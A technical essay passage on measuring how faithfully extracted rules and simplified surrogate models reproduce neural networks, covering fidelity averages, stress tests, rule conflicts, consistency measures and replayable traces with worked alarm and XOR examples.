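| Diagnosing faults in telephone lines | 89.3% |
| Finding promoters, which are control regions in DNA | 89.1% |

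These figures are averages over held-out examples from the same datasets. Craven chose such examples so that the score would reflect how often different inputs occur. The figures are therefore good evidence about typical inputs but almost no evidence about combinations that the datasets lack.

Craven then varied how TREPAN sampled inputs. When it drew its queries evenly from the input space, fidelity was considerably worse on heart disease, word stress and telephone faults. When it used no artificial inputs, fidelity was worse on heart disease, word stress and promoters, but better on telephone faults. Craven attributes the improvement to the many known dependencies among the telephone inputs, which made the artificial samples misleading.

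The comparison with even sampling is biased, however, because the test examples came from the usual distribution, which favours a tree built from similar queries. A tree built from evenly spread queries might have been more faithful on rare inputs, but this test could not have shown that.

*Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025) states that a surrogate built from a finite number of points has to fill in the gaps between them, so its error depends on how densely the points lie. TREPAN's trees therefore deserve the most trust where its queries were dense. More queries can help. In *Tree Based Methods for Rule Extraction from Artificial Neural Networks*, Dancey (2008) found that the fidelity of ExTree, a later extractor, rose with the number of generated inputs on an artificial sine-wave problem. But adding queries from the same distribution fills the gaps slowly where that distribution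 is thin.

Researchers who study how outsiders copy models have a reason to measure fidelity across the whole input space, since a copy should behave like the original everywhere. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) measured the fidelity of copied models in two ways and found the same trends in both. It then focused on the measure that better reflected the whole input space.

Fidelity does not always fall when conditions change. Craven also applied TREPAN to a network that controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building, using only data from periods when passengers were travelling down. The resulting tree, which had four internal nodes, chose the same action as the network in 89.4% of new states with downward traffic, 90.8% with traffic in both directions, and 91.9% when the upward traffic was doubled. Most disagreements came in states where the network rated stopping and continuing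 about equally, so they probably mattered little.

The alarm rules, however, can fail to fire when the network's output is as high as 0.4, half its maximum of 0.8. All the lift data came from runs controlled by the network. If the tree controlled the lifts, its different choices would lead to different states, where the 90% figure might not hold.

### Simplified models on new kinds of input

The lift experiment varied the traffic but kept the same building. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on kinds of input that were missing from the training data. A transformer contains attention heads, which set how much each earlier symbol influences the next prediction. They compare a list of numbers for the current position with a list for each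 earlier one.

Researchers often simplify these lists before trying to interpret them. Friedman and colleagues tested two simplifications. One compressed the lists to a few dimensions, and the other sorted them into clusters and replaced each list with the centre of its cluster. Earlier researchers used clustering to extract discrete rules from recurrent networks, so the experiment is close to rule extraction, though it produces no written rules. Friedman and colleagues fitted both simplifications to 1,000 training sequences, put the simplified lists back into the network, and compared its predictions with the original network's.

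The first task was to close brackets correctly. The training set had 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. A version of the network compressed from 32 dimensions to four made the same predictions as the original nearly 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the compressed version's predictions differed considerably from it. When the nesting went deeper than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. An eight-dimensional version failed on some strings of depth 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly.

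Anyone who studied the simplified version would therefore have underestimated the network. Another simplification, which required no fitting to data, gave all the attention to the single highest-scoring symbol. It stayed faithful on new patterns but did slightly better than the original on deeper nesting, so anyone who studied it would have overestimated the network. Because the error can go either way, one can't correct for it by assuming that the network is a little more capable than its simplified version.

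A repeat of the test used larger transformers trained to predict the next character in Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was widest for names that had already appeared in the same function. When one attention head was simplified, agreement was 75% on Java and as low as 61% on the other languages. There was no discernible gap for more deeply nested Java code.

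Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified versions keep the features that vary most, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and lose finer ones that the network needs only for harder inputs. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but an important but weakly represented feature could still be lost.

The paper's appendix qualifies the bracket result. The strings with familiar patterns were much shorter than the training strings, so they weren't a random sample of the training distribution. When Friedman and colleagues drew new strings at random from that distribution, nearly all had unfamiliar patterns, and the results were almost the same as on the long strings with new patterns. An ordinary held-out sample would therefore have revealed this gap. This qualification doesn't apply to the results on deeper nesting and on other programming languages. However,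 the networks were all small, and each test simplified only one component. Simplifying several at once might produce larger gaps.

Later work on other kinds of surrogate supports the caution, with some exceptions. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined whether open language models can explain closed ones. It found that neither matching predictions nor matching mechanisms guaranteed matching attributions, which are estimates of how much each part of the input contributed. It recommends validating a surrogate at the level of analysis at which it will be used.

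*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Explanations from two smaller models reached over 90% fidelity to explanations computed from GPT-4o, and the findings from three main datasets generally held on three more. However, the method screens the smaller models before relying on their explanations, so its success partly supports checking each new use.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, still treats the fidelity of stand-in models as a problem that needs better methods. It gives the example of researchers searching for mechanisms of deception, where finding none in the stand-in does not guarantee that the original has none.

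### Finding the disagreements that an average hides

The easiest remedy is to state where the test inputs came from. A reader who knows that 95% of them came from normal operation can see why a fidelity score of 98.75% is unimpressive. But this only warns the reader that there may be a problem, without locating it. The inputs may also stop matching the stated distribution after the machine goes into service, which is a reason to monitor agreement in operation.

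Reporting fidelity by region tells us more. The alarm rules score 100% when both readings are at most 0.6, 100% when both are above it, and 67% when exactly one is, which shows where the rules go wrong. But someone has to choose the regions, and a poor choice can hide the disagreement in an average again. Some regions may also go untested. If the two sensors had always given equal readings, the third region would have contained no inputs, and a report that listed only the scores might have left it out.

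A stress set contains inputs chosen because they are likely to be difficult, such as the deeper brackets or the unfamiliar programming languages. It can reveal failures that ordinary data would almost never show, but only the kinds someone thought to test for. Passing one stress set is also weak evidence of passing another. For example, Friedman and colleagues' single-symbol attention passed the test on new patterns but failed the one on deeper nesting.

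Lakkaraju and colleagues go further and use difficult inputs to build the explanation. Their method looks for rules with the highest fidelity under the worst of many small shifts in the inputs. On the bail data, the fidelity of a single rule set built this way fell only from 64% to 61% when tested on the other state. MUSE fell from 75% to 59%, so the single rule set was much worse on the original data and barely better on the other state. Using a separate rule set for each of several subgroups gave 82% and 77%, but left more for a person to read. The method considers only limited changes to a small number of inputs, and for rules it tries only a sample of those changes, so fidelity could still drop sharply under a larger change in conditions.

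One can also search for the input on which two models differ most. Wei and colleagues call the size of this difference the *maximum deviation*. They search a "certification set", meant to contain every input the model might receive, however unlikely. How often an input occurs doesn't affect the result, so it doesn't matter that a machine is normal 95% of the time. They compare a new model with one already considered safe, but the same idea applies to rules and a reference network.

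For two decision trees in which each split tests one feature, the search for the input where they disagree most is exact and fast. Each leaf gives a constant answer, so the search only has to compare pairs of leaves that overlap. Trees with 20 and 30 leaves need at most 600 comparisons. The search is harder for larger models. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), even deciding whether one tree is equivalent to an ensemble of trees is NP-hard. When one of the two models is a black box, Wei and colleagues find that being able to read the other does not help. The search then has to query the black box and may stop before it reaches the input with the largest disagreement. Unless a search is exhaustive, failing to find a disagreement does not prove that the models agree. Proving agreement over a whole region requires different methods.

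The result also depends on what one searches for. The strongest alarm that the rules miss is at x1 = 0.6 and x2 = 1, where the network outputs 0.4. The numerical surrogate from the R² example outputs 0.4 where both readings exceed 0.6 and 0.025 elsewhere, so it differs from the network by 0.375 at that point. The difference is larger, 0.4, when both readings are 1, but there both models clearly signal an alarm. A search that returned only the largest numerical difference would find this second point and overlook the missed alarm, which is the more serious error.

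Someone therefore has to examine what the search returns. In one of Wei and colleagues' mortgage examples, a new model favoured applicants who had requested preapproval, even though their debts were more than 52% of their income. The trusted tree gave them a low chance of approval, and an expert might well prefer the tree's prediction. In another example, the new model seemed more sensible because it distinguished between applicants whom the tree had grouped together. When rules are meant to explain a network, every disagreement with the network is an error in the rules, but the error may be trivial or involve an input that could never occur.

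A worst case also doesn't show how common the problem is. For the alarm, the search found a point where one sensor is at its maximum and the other is no higher than 0.6, so the natural next step is to measure fidelity around that point. Over all readings with exactly one value above 0.6, fidelity is 67%, which shows that the missed alarm was not an isolated case.

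## What makes an explanation consistent?

We can find some faults in a rule set without running the network at all, for instance when two rules give different answers for the same input. Researchers often call rules without such faults "consistent", but they use the word for other properties too. In their review, El Mekkaoui and colleagues first use it for the 1995 criterion of agreement between training sessions, and later name it, next to coverage, as a basis for scoring a single candidate rule. At least four meanings are in use, and each needs its own test:

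| Property | Definition | Test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No rule conflicts | no input meets the conditions of two rules that give different outputs | compare the rules in pairs |
| Obeyable rules | at least one network could obey all the rules | find a contradiction, or construct such a network |
| Same explanation, same output | inputs that receive the same explanation get the same output from the network | group test inputs by explanation and compare the network's outputs within each group |
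| Run-to-run consistency | rules extracted after separate training runs classify inputs alike | extract rules from several trained networks and count the inputs on which all the rule sets agree |

### Rules that contradict each other

The alarm's three rules never conflict. Rule A applies only when x1 is above 0.6, and rule B only when it is at or below 0.6, so they never apply together. The second sensor separates A from C in the same way. B and C both apply when both readings are at most 0.6, but they give the same answer.

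Even so, B and C are wrong about the network wherever they miss one of its alarms. B misses alarms on 8% of the square, or 13% of the inputs it covers, and C misses them on another 8%. These misses account for the whole gap between 84% and 100% fidelity, so a lack of conflicts doesn't establish fidelity.

A conflict, on the other hand, proves that something is wrong. Suppose the extraction method had also returned a fourth rule:

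- Rule D: alarm if x1 exceeds 0.9.

C and D both apply when x1 is above 0.9 and x2 is at most 0.6. This strip has an area of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, or 6% of the square. The network gives only one output for each input, so at each point in the strip one of the two rules is wrong. We have to run the network to find out which. Within the strip, it raises an alarm on 3.5% of the square, where C is wrong, and no alarm on the other 2.5%, where D is wrong.

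Finding such strips is easy when every condition is a set of limits on separate inputs, because the condition then describes a box. Two boxes overlap exactly when their ranges overlap on every input. Two ranges overlap if the higher of their lower limits is below the lower of their upper limits, and these two limits are the edges of the overlap. For C and D, the shared range is 0.9 to 1 on x1 and 0 to 0.6 on x2. If the two limits are equal, the ranges overlap only if both rules include that value. A and B meet at x1 = 0.6, which only B includes, so they do not overlap.

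A set of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair needs at most one comparison per input. The four alarm rules make six pairs and need at most 12 comparisons. Ten thousand rules over 14 inputs make about 50 million pairs and need at most 700 million comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Random testing is a poor substitute because 10,000 random points have only a 1% chance of hitting a conflict that covers one millionth of the input space.

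*Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to avoid many of these comparisons. It treats each row in a table of business rules, such as rules for granting loans, as a box. The algorithm sweeps along one input at a time and compares only rules whose ranges include the same point. How much this helps depends on the rules. If every box overlaps every other, the algorithm still has to report every pair.

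Checking rules in pairs is enough only if each rule specifies a single output. With three classes, any two of the rules "not class 1", "not class 2" and "not class 3" are compatible, but no class satisfies all three. Oblique rules also need a different test, because their regions have slanted sides. Standard linear programming can determine whether two such regions overlap.

### How order hides a conflict

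Software that runs rules needs a policy for inputs that match more than one of them. Calvanese and colleagues describe four policies in the standard notation for these tables:

- *Unique*: at most one rule may apply to an input.
- *Any*: several rules may apply, provided that they give the same output.
- *Priority*: the applicable rule with the highest priority decides.
- *First*: the applicable rule that comes first in the table decides.

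Rules A, B and C break the first policy because B and C overlap, but they satisfy the second. Adding D breaks the second policy too. Under "priority" or "first", any set of rules produces a single output for every input it covers, so the conflict seems to disappear.

If D comes first, the alarm sounds throughout the disputed strip, and fidelity rises from 84% to 85%. If D comes last, it has no effect, because A and C together cover every input D covers, and fidelity stays at 84%. Neither score shows that two of the rules contradict each other.

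Ordering also changes what the rules mean. With D in front, C, which is written as "no alarm if x2 is at most 0.6", applies only if x1 is also at most 0.9. A reader can supply this unwritten condition when there are four rules, but in a list of several hundred, nobody can interpret the last rule without working through all the others. It is therefore better to run the overlap test before ordering the rules, and to report the share of inputs in conflict next to the fidelity score.

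### Could any network obey the rules?

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, starts from the rules alone and asks which networks could obey them. He calls a rule set *consistent* if at least one network obeys every rule, and *contradictory* otherwise. The set is *exhaustive* if the rules allow at most one output for each input, and *defective* otherwise. "At most one" includes none, so a contradictory set can still be exhaustive. For the alarm's yes/no answer, all four combinations are possible:

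| Rules | Inputs in conflict | Inputs with no rule | In Wurm's terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B and C | 0% | 0% | consistent and exhaustive |
| A | 0% | 84% | consistent but defective |
| A, B, C and D | 6% | 0% | contradictory but exhaustive |
| C and D | 6% | 36% | contradictory and defective |

A, B and C are consistent because a network that outputs ReLU(min(x1, x2) − 0.6) would satisfy them all, and ReLU units can compute the minimum of two numbers. That network is not the reference network, so a rule set can be consistent and exhaustive and still describe a different network from the one it came from.

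A network can't always satisfy a set of rules, even if none of them conflict. For example, no input meets the conditions of both "the output is 0 if x1 is at most 0.5" and "the output is 1 if x1 is above 0.5", but a ReLU network can't satisfy both rules because its output can't jump from 0 to 1 without passing through the values between. The rules "the output is at least 0.2" and "the output is at most 0.5" can apply to the same input, and a network can easily satisfy both.

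Wurm proves that a suitable network exists if there are gaps between the regions where the rules apply and each rule allows at least one output. The proof uses a function that stays at one allowed value across each rule's region, with slopes joining the regions. A ReLU network can compute this function because ReLU networks can reproduce any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces with rational coefficients.

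In general, though, Wurm finds that deciding either property is co-NP-hard. This means that it is at least as hard as proving that a logical formula can never be true, which no known algorithm does in reasonable time for every formula. (He also studies how hard it is to check rules against one given network, which is a separate problem.)

His proof for consistency turns any such formula into two rules. The first sets the output to 0 everywhere. The second sets it to 1 at every combination of zeros and ones that makes the formula true. If no combination does, the second rule never applies, and a network that always outputs 0 satisfies both. If any combination does, the rules contradict each other there. A method that could always decide quickly whether the rules were consistent could therefore decide just as quickly whether the formula can be made true.

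This is compatible with the fast overlap test because Wurm allows a single condition to combine ranges with "and", "or" and "not" in any way, so one condition can contain the whole formula. When each condition is a single box and each conclusion is a single class, comparing rules in pairs still finds every conflict.

Checking that rules are exhaustive, meaning that they leave no gaps, is harder. In the proof, Wurm divides part of the input space into cells, one for each way of making a formula's variables true or false, and sets the output to 0 in every cell where the formula is false. The rules then leave a gap only if some combination makes the formula true. The paper is a single-author preprint, and this proof contains a small error. As printed, the rules do not fix the output anywhere outside the cells, so they could never be exhaustive. Adding a rule that sets the output to 0 there fixes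 the proof.

The repaired result also holds for plain boxes. Each formula is a list of requirements that must all be met, so it is false wherever any requirement fails, and the inputs that fail a given requirement form a box. With many inputs, it may therefore take little computation to show that box-shaped rules never conflict but a great deal to show that they cover everything. A decision tree's rules neither conflict nor leave gaps, because every input reaches exactly one leaf.

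Wurm interprets fuzzy rules such as "if x1 is high, the output is high" as statements that the output never falls as x1 rises. A set of such rules is always consistent, because a network with a constant output obeys all of them. The set is never exhaustive, because that constant can be any number.

### What finitely many rules can fix

One of Wurm's theorems is that if a finite set of rules is both consistent and exhaustive for a ReLU network, the network's output must be constant. The theorem covers oblique rules, M-of-N rules and rules that test one input at a time. Taken at face value, it would mean that no such set of rules can fully determine a network whose output varies.

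The proof assumes that a network obeys the rules and isn't constant. Then there is a small box of inputs where its output changes at a steady rate and the same rules apply throughout. We can then build a second network that shifts each input inside the box slightly to one side, leaves the edges and everything outside unchanged, and then applies the original network. Every output it gives in the box is one the original gave somewhere in the same box, so the rules allow it. The second network therefore obeys every rule but computes a different function, so the rules don't fix the output.

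The printed formula for moving the inputs leaves out the direction of the move and a factor of one half. The surrounding text gives both, and the argument works once they are restored.

The argument requires an output that changes gradually, but a class label changes abruptly. For example, the alarm's exact oblique rule, "alarm if x1 + x2 exceeds 1.2", and a second rule, "no alarm if x1 + x2 is at most 1.2", together determine the yes/no answer for every possible input, and that answer isn't constant. The theorem therefore applies only to the number that the alarm network computes before its decision procedure, and doesn't limit exact rules for a classifier's decisions.

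Even for that number, a finite set of rules can come close. One rule can give the output as 0 when x1 + x2 is at most 1.2, which covers 68% of the square. On the rest, the output rises from 0 to 0.8. Eight more rules, each for a strip in which x1 + x2 rises by 0.1, can give the output to within 0.1, and eighty rules for narrower strips can give it to within 0.01. No finite number of strips makes the rules exact, but few readers would need more precision than that.

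The limit also depends on Wurm's definition of a rule, in which the condition may refer only to the input and the conclusion only to the output. The statement "if x1 + x2 exceeds 1.2, the output is x1 + x2 − 1.2" breaks this restriction because its conclusion refers to the input. Together with the rule for zero, it describes the alarm network exactly. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) compares surrogate trees that similarly use a simple formula in each leaf instead of a single value. For numerical outputs, the theorem seems to me more an argument for such formulas than a limit on explanation.

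### Same explanation, same output

Another meaning of the word concerns explanations of individual decisions. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, consider systems that attach an explanation to each input. If two inputs receive the same explanation, the network should give them the same output. They define two measures for an input x:

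consistency at x = chance that the network gives x and x′ the same output, where x′ is a random input that *receives* the same explanation as x

sufficiency at x = the same chance, where x′ is a random input to which x's explanation *applies*, whether or not x′ receives it

Averaging over all inputs gives a score for the whole system. For the alarm, suppose that the operator sees the first of rules A, B and C that applies, and that readings are spread evenly over the square:

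| Rule shown | Share of inputs | Share of these on which the network alarms | Chance that two of these inputs get the same output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| B | 60% | 13.3% | 76.9% |
| C | 24% | 33.3% | 55.6% |

The system's consistency is the weighted average of the last column, 75.5%. Sufficiency is slightly higher, at 77.1%. Rule C also applies to inputs where both readings are at most 0.6, although the operator sees rule B for those. The network is silent on all of them, which makes C look more reliable. In a decision tree, an explanation applies only to the inputs in its own leaf, so consistency and sufficiency are always equal.

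Consistency and sufficiency can differ more in real explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example from Anchors, a method that explains a prediction with a box around the input in which the model mostly gives the same answer. In a test on census records, the model predicted a low income for all 2,364 people who received one particular explanation, so consistency was 100%. But the explanation applied to 7,438 people, and the model predicted a low income for only 7,049 of them, so sufficiency was 95%.

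Neither measure depends on the answer the explanation gives. If we reversed all three alarm rules, so that A meant "no alarm" and B and C meant "alarm", fidelity would fall from 84% to 16%, but consistency would still be 75.5%. Consistency measures how much the choice of rule reveals about the network's output. Someone who saw only the rule's letter and always guessed the more common output for that letter would be wrong 16% of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the gap between consistency and 100% is always between one and two times this error rate. Here the gap is 24.5%, which is between 16% and 32%.

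To estimate either measure from a sample, one needs explanations that recur. Dasgupta and colleagues tested four ways of highlighting words in film reviews to explain a simple classifier:

| Words highlighted | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency | Explanations that occurred only once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The word with the largest weight | 0.69 | 0.71 | 50% |
| Words chosen by Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 | 44% |
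| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 | 39% |
| All the words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

Highlighting every word is perfectly consistent by definition, since identical reviews get identical predictions. It still scores zero because no two reviews in the sample were the same, and the estimator assigns zero to any explanation that appears only once. This may also partly explain the low scores in the other rows.

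Consistency is also hard to estimate for long rule lists. When Dasgupta and colleagues treated decision trees as explanations of their own predictions, the true consistency score was 1, but a tree with 2,048 leaves needed 4,300 test inputs before the estimate reached 0.9. If an explainer never gives the same explanation twice, no finite sample can determine its score. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that two such explainers can look identical on every sample even though one has a true score of 1 and the other 0.5.

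### Rules from separate training runs

The oldest of the four meanings is the one in the 1995 criteria of Andrews and colleagues. Schaaf and colleagues turned it into a formula:

run-to-run consistency = share of test inputs on which the rule sets from all S training runs give the same output

They used it in 2019 to test L1-orthogonal regularisation, which adds two penalties during training. One pushes many weights towards zero, and the other discourages units in the same layer from having similar patterns of weights. The aim is a network that a small decision tree can imitate. For each setting, they trained ten networks from different random starting weights and extracted a tree from each. The table gives consistency, with average fidelity in brackets:

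| Dataset | Smallest trees | Medium trees | Largest trees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Titanic | 70% (98%) | 100% (93%) | 100% (91%) |
| Mushroom | 90% (100%) | 93% (99%) | 100% (98%) |
| Adult | 82% (100%) | 88% (98%) | 92% (95%) |
| Diabetes | 84% (100%) | 59% (98%) | 87% (96%) |

Stronger penalties gave smaller trees and higher fidelity, but usually lower consistency. Schaaf and colleagues offer two explanations: trees are unstable, because a different test near the root changes everything below it, and the ten networks differ from one another.

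The formula is strict because an input counts as a failure if even one tree gives a different answer. If each tree independently differed from a common answer on 5% of inputs, two trees would agree on about 90% of inputs, but ten would agree on only about 60%. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs, and it is useful to report the average agreement between pairs of trees as well. A high score can also be worthless, since ten rule sets that never raise an alarm agree on every input.

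### Did the extraction change, or the network?

Suppose a second training run gives the alarm network a bias of −1.1 instead of −1.2. It now raises an alarm when x1 + x2 exceeds 1.1, which happens on 40.5% of the square instead of 32%. The exact oblique rules for the two networks disagree on 8.5% of inputs, so their run-to-run consistency is 91.5%. Both rule sets have 100% fidelity, so the disagreement comes from the networks themselves, and any two rule sets that agreed on every input would be wrong about at least one network.

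Disagreement between runs is not in itself a fault for someone who wants to understand one reference network. It matters more to someone who wants to learn about the data or the training method, because a rule that appears in only one run out of ten may be an accident of that run.

The simplest way to separate the two causes is to compare the networks directly on the same test inputs. Where only the published scores are available, we can still work out a minimum. If the trees differ on an input and the networks do not, at least one tree must have departed from its own network. Therefore:

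share of inputs on which the networks differ ≥ (1 − run-to-run consistency) − sum of the trees' disagreements with their own networks

In one of the Mushroom settings, where Schaaf and colleagues used a different formula for the second penalty, consistency was only 52%, although fidelity rounded to 100%. If that fidelity is the average for the same ten trees, the trees disagreed with their networks on at most 5% of inputs in total. The networks must then have differed from one another on at least 42% of inputs, even allowing for rounding.

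One bad run might explain this. About 52% of the mushrooms in the dataset are edible, so one network that classified every mushroom as edible would produce the same score even if the other nine were perfect. The average agreement between pairs would still be about 90%. Schaaf and colleagues don't report the individual runs, so this is only a guess.

One can isolate the effect of the extraction by repeating it on a fixed model. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, did this with a random forest trained on simulated data. They extracted a tree from the same forest 100 times, with fresh artificial inputs each time. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of inputs on average, and raising the limit on artificial inputs per node made little difference to this. But the trees' structure varied between extractions until the limit reached a million, when all 100 trees had the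 same structure.

The method compares the best split at each node with the alternatives and estimates the chance that a different split would score best on a new sample. If that chance is too high, the method generates more inputs. Halving the difference between the scores of two splits roughly quadruples the number of inputs needed. Even with a limit of 500,000 inputs per split, only 86 of 100 repetitions on real data from a depression questionnaire produced the same tree structure.

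The alarm's two sensors are interchangeable, so only chance decides which one the tree tests first. A tree that starts with x1 and another that starts with x2 can both express rules A, B and C exactly. They would then classify every input the same way, so no number of inputs would be enough to tell them apart. Run-to-run consistency would be 100%, but a reader who assumes the first test is the most important would draw different conclusions from the two trees.

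Comparing structures requires deciding which differences matter. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) treats two trees as equivalent if they test the same variables at the same nodes, even if the thresholds differ. That makes sense for someone who wants to know which inputs matter, but for an alarm, the difference between thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9 could be critical.

Zhou and colleagues accept an unstable tree if it replaces the model, because the tree then makes the predictions. If the tree is meant to explain the original model, they want its structure to be reproducible. They didn't test whether retraining the forest would also change the tree, so their experiment measures only the variation from extraction.

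Rule sets are harder to compare when they come from decompositional methods, which describe a network's hidden units. Two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways, so their rules may disagree even though both sets are correct. Comparing outputs can't show whether the rules are correct, because that depends on the steps inside each network.

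## Can the explanation be run, and do its steps match the network's?

Fidelity compares only outputs, but many explanations also describe steps between input and output. To check those steps, we need a record of them. An *executable trace* is a record of the rules that fired and the facts they derived, complete enough for someone else to re-run it and get the same output.

Ordinary logs often leave out information needed to re-run the rules. Suppose the alarm uses all four rules, A to D, and the readings are x1 = 0.95 and x2 = 0.4. Rule C gives no alarm, Rule D gives an alarm, and the alarm sounds because D comes first in the list. If the log contains only the names of the two rules, someone who re-runs them in alphabetical order will get no alarm.

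| A trace needs | In this example | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the exact input | x1 = 0.95, x2 = 0.4 | a rounded reading may land on the other side of a threshold |
| the version of the rules | A to D, with thresholds 0.6 and 0.9 | someone may replay the input on rules that have since changed |
| the rules that fired | C and D | nobody can see that two rules conflicted |
| the intermediate facts | x1 exceeds 0.9; x2 is at most 0.6 | nobody can find the first wrong step |
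| the tie-break | D comes first | the replay may give the opposite answer |
| the output | alarm | there is nothing to compare the replay with |

Rounding the logged readings is an easy mistake. With readings of 0.6004 and 0.7, Rule A raises the alarm. If the log stores the first reading as 0.60, Rule B applies during the replay and the alarm does not sound.

A successful replay proves that the recorded rules turn the recorded input into the recorded output. Replay doesn't use the network, so it can't show whether the rules match it. If we reversed the conclusion of every alarm rule, the new traces would replay just as well. To check the match, someone has to run the network on the same input and compare its output, then its steps, with those of the rules.

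### External and internal fidelity

*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (Bonasera and Carrizosa, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of fidelity. *External fidelity*, which earlier sections called fidelity, is agreement between the surrogate's predictions and the original model's. *Internal fidelity* is agreement between how the two models reach their predictions. External fidelity does not guarantee internal fidelity, which is much harder to assess.

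Bonasera and Carrizosa describe a test of internal fidelity that works for any type of model. One ranks the input features by their importance to each model, then calculates how similar the rankings are, for example with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of features in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

Five features make ten pairs. If the two rankings disagree about one pair, tau is (9 − 1) ÷ 10 = 0.8.

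This test shows whether the models rely on the same inputs, but not whether they combine them in the same way. The alarm network adds its two readings, while the rules compare each reading with 0.6. Both give the two sensors equal importance, so comparing importance would not reveal this difference. Finding it requires looking at the intermediate steps.

### How xDNN(ASP) builds its program

The logic programs that Trieu and Son extract contain such steps, in the form of rules about individual hidden units. Their system, xDNN(ASP), whose accuracy figures left its fidelity uncertain, uses answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver works out which facts follow from a set of rules. An answer set is a collection of facts that fits all the rules, with a justification for each fact.

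Trieu and Son illustrate the method on a small network that learned XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two yes/no inputs is 1. It has four units in its first hidden layer and two in its second. All units use tanh, an S-shaped function that always rises with its input and stays between −1 and 1. The training data was the four-row XOR table, repeated twice.

Only one unit from each hidden layer appears in the final rules. The table calls them the lower unit (first layer) and the upper unit (second layer):

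| Input | Lower unit | Upper unit | Right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) | 0.223 | −0.441 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 0.746 | −0.231 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 0.702 | 0.521 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 0.923 | −0.372 | 0 |

The method works backwards from the answer. It first uses C5.0, a program that learns decision trees, to predict the right answers from the activations of the second hidden layer. The resulting tree separates the classes using only the upper unit. The answer is 0 if that unit's activation is at most −0.372, and 1 otherwise.

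The system then has to explain why the upper unit is at most −0.372. It marks this condition as true or false for every training input, and C5.0 looks for a way to predict the marks from the first hidden layer. The condition turns out to be true when the lower unit is at most 0.223 or above 0.746. A last round of the same procedure predicts those two conditions from the inputs. The result is a program of six rules. In words, with "low" and "high" standing for the thresholds just given, they are:

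1. The answer is 0 if the upper unit is low.
2. The answer is 1 if the program cannot derive that the upper unit is low.
3. The upper unit is low if the lower unit is low.
4. The upper unit is low if the lower unit is high.
5. The lower unit is low if neither input is above 0.
6. The lower unit is high if both inputs are above 0.

For the input (1,1), the program derives that the lower unit is high, then that the upper unit is low, and then that the answer is 0. The answer set contains these three facts and the two inputs. The third fact also includes the number of the rule that produced it and that rule's confidence, the share of matching training examples it classified correctly (here 100%).

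The trace for the input (0,1) is much shorter. The program cannot derive anything about either unit, so it answers 1 by default, and the answer set contains only the inputs and the answer. The same happens for (1,0), although the upper unit's activation is −0.231 in one case and 0.521 in the other. A reader who wants to know why the network answered 1 learns only that no reason for answering 0 applied.

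No conclusion in the program depends, through a chain of rules, on the failure to derive that same conclusion, so every input has exactly one answer set and a replay always gives the same facts. In larger programs, several rules may predict different classes for one input. Trieu and Son then choose the class that most rules predict and break ties by the highest confidence, so a trace must include those counts and confidences.

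### What in the program is real

The two units exist in the network, and the thresholds are activations the network produced during training. Anyone with the network can run an input, read both activations, and check the facts the program derived about them.

That check needs the exact thresholds, and the program's labels are not exact enough. The lower unit's limits are labelled 0.223235 and 0.745526, but the actual activations are 0.22323501 and 0.74552625. On (0,0), the activation is just above the first label, so it fails the test for "low". On (0,1), it is just above the second, so it passes the test for "high". An auditor who applied the labels to the network's activations would get the wrong answer for both inputs. The program's answers are unaffected because it uses the labels only as names and never compares them with an activation.

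C5.0 derived the relations between the units from activations alone, and the method never uses the weights that connect the two layers. C5.0 also learned the first pair of rules from the correct answers in the training data, not from the network's outputs, so it would have fitted those rules to the correct answer even where the network was wrong.

One of the fitted relations cannot describe how the units work. The upper unit applies tanh to a weighted sum of the activations of all four first-layer units. Tanh rises with that sum, so if the other three units stay fixed, raising the lower unit can only move the upper unit in one direction. In the program, however, the upper unit is low when the lower unit is low or high, but not when it is in between. This pattern fits the four training inputs only because the other three units change at the same time.

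Trieu and Son also use their programs to estimate which hidden units matter. They score a unit's impact by multiplying the number of times it appears in rule conclusions by the number of times it appears in rule conditions. In a network with 128 hidden units, a small group had most of the total impact. A new network they then trained with only ten hidden units was about as accurate. This result is useful for designing networks for this task, but it is weak evidence that the original network relied on the high-scoring units. A more direct test would be to switch off all the other units in the original network.

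### Two ways to compute XOR

Two systems can agree on every input and still take different steps. For example, a network can compute XOR with two hidden units that output 0 or 1. One unit computes OR (at least one input is 1), the other computes AND (both inputs are 1), and the network outputs 1 when the OR unit outputs 1 and the AND unit outputs 0. A program offered as an explanation might also compute XOR, but by checking whether only the first input is 1 or only the second input is 1.

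| Input | OR unit | AND unit | Network's answer | Only the first | Only the second | Program's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

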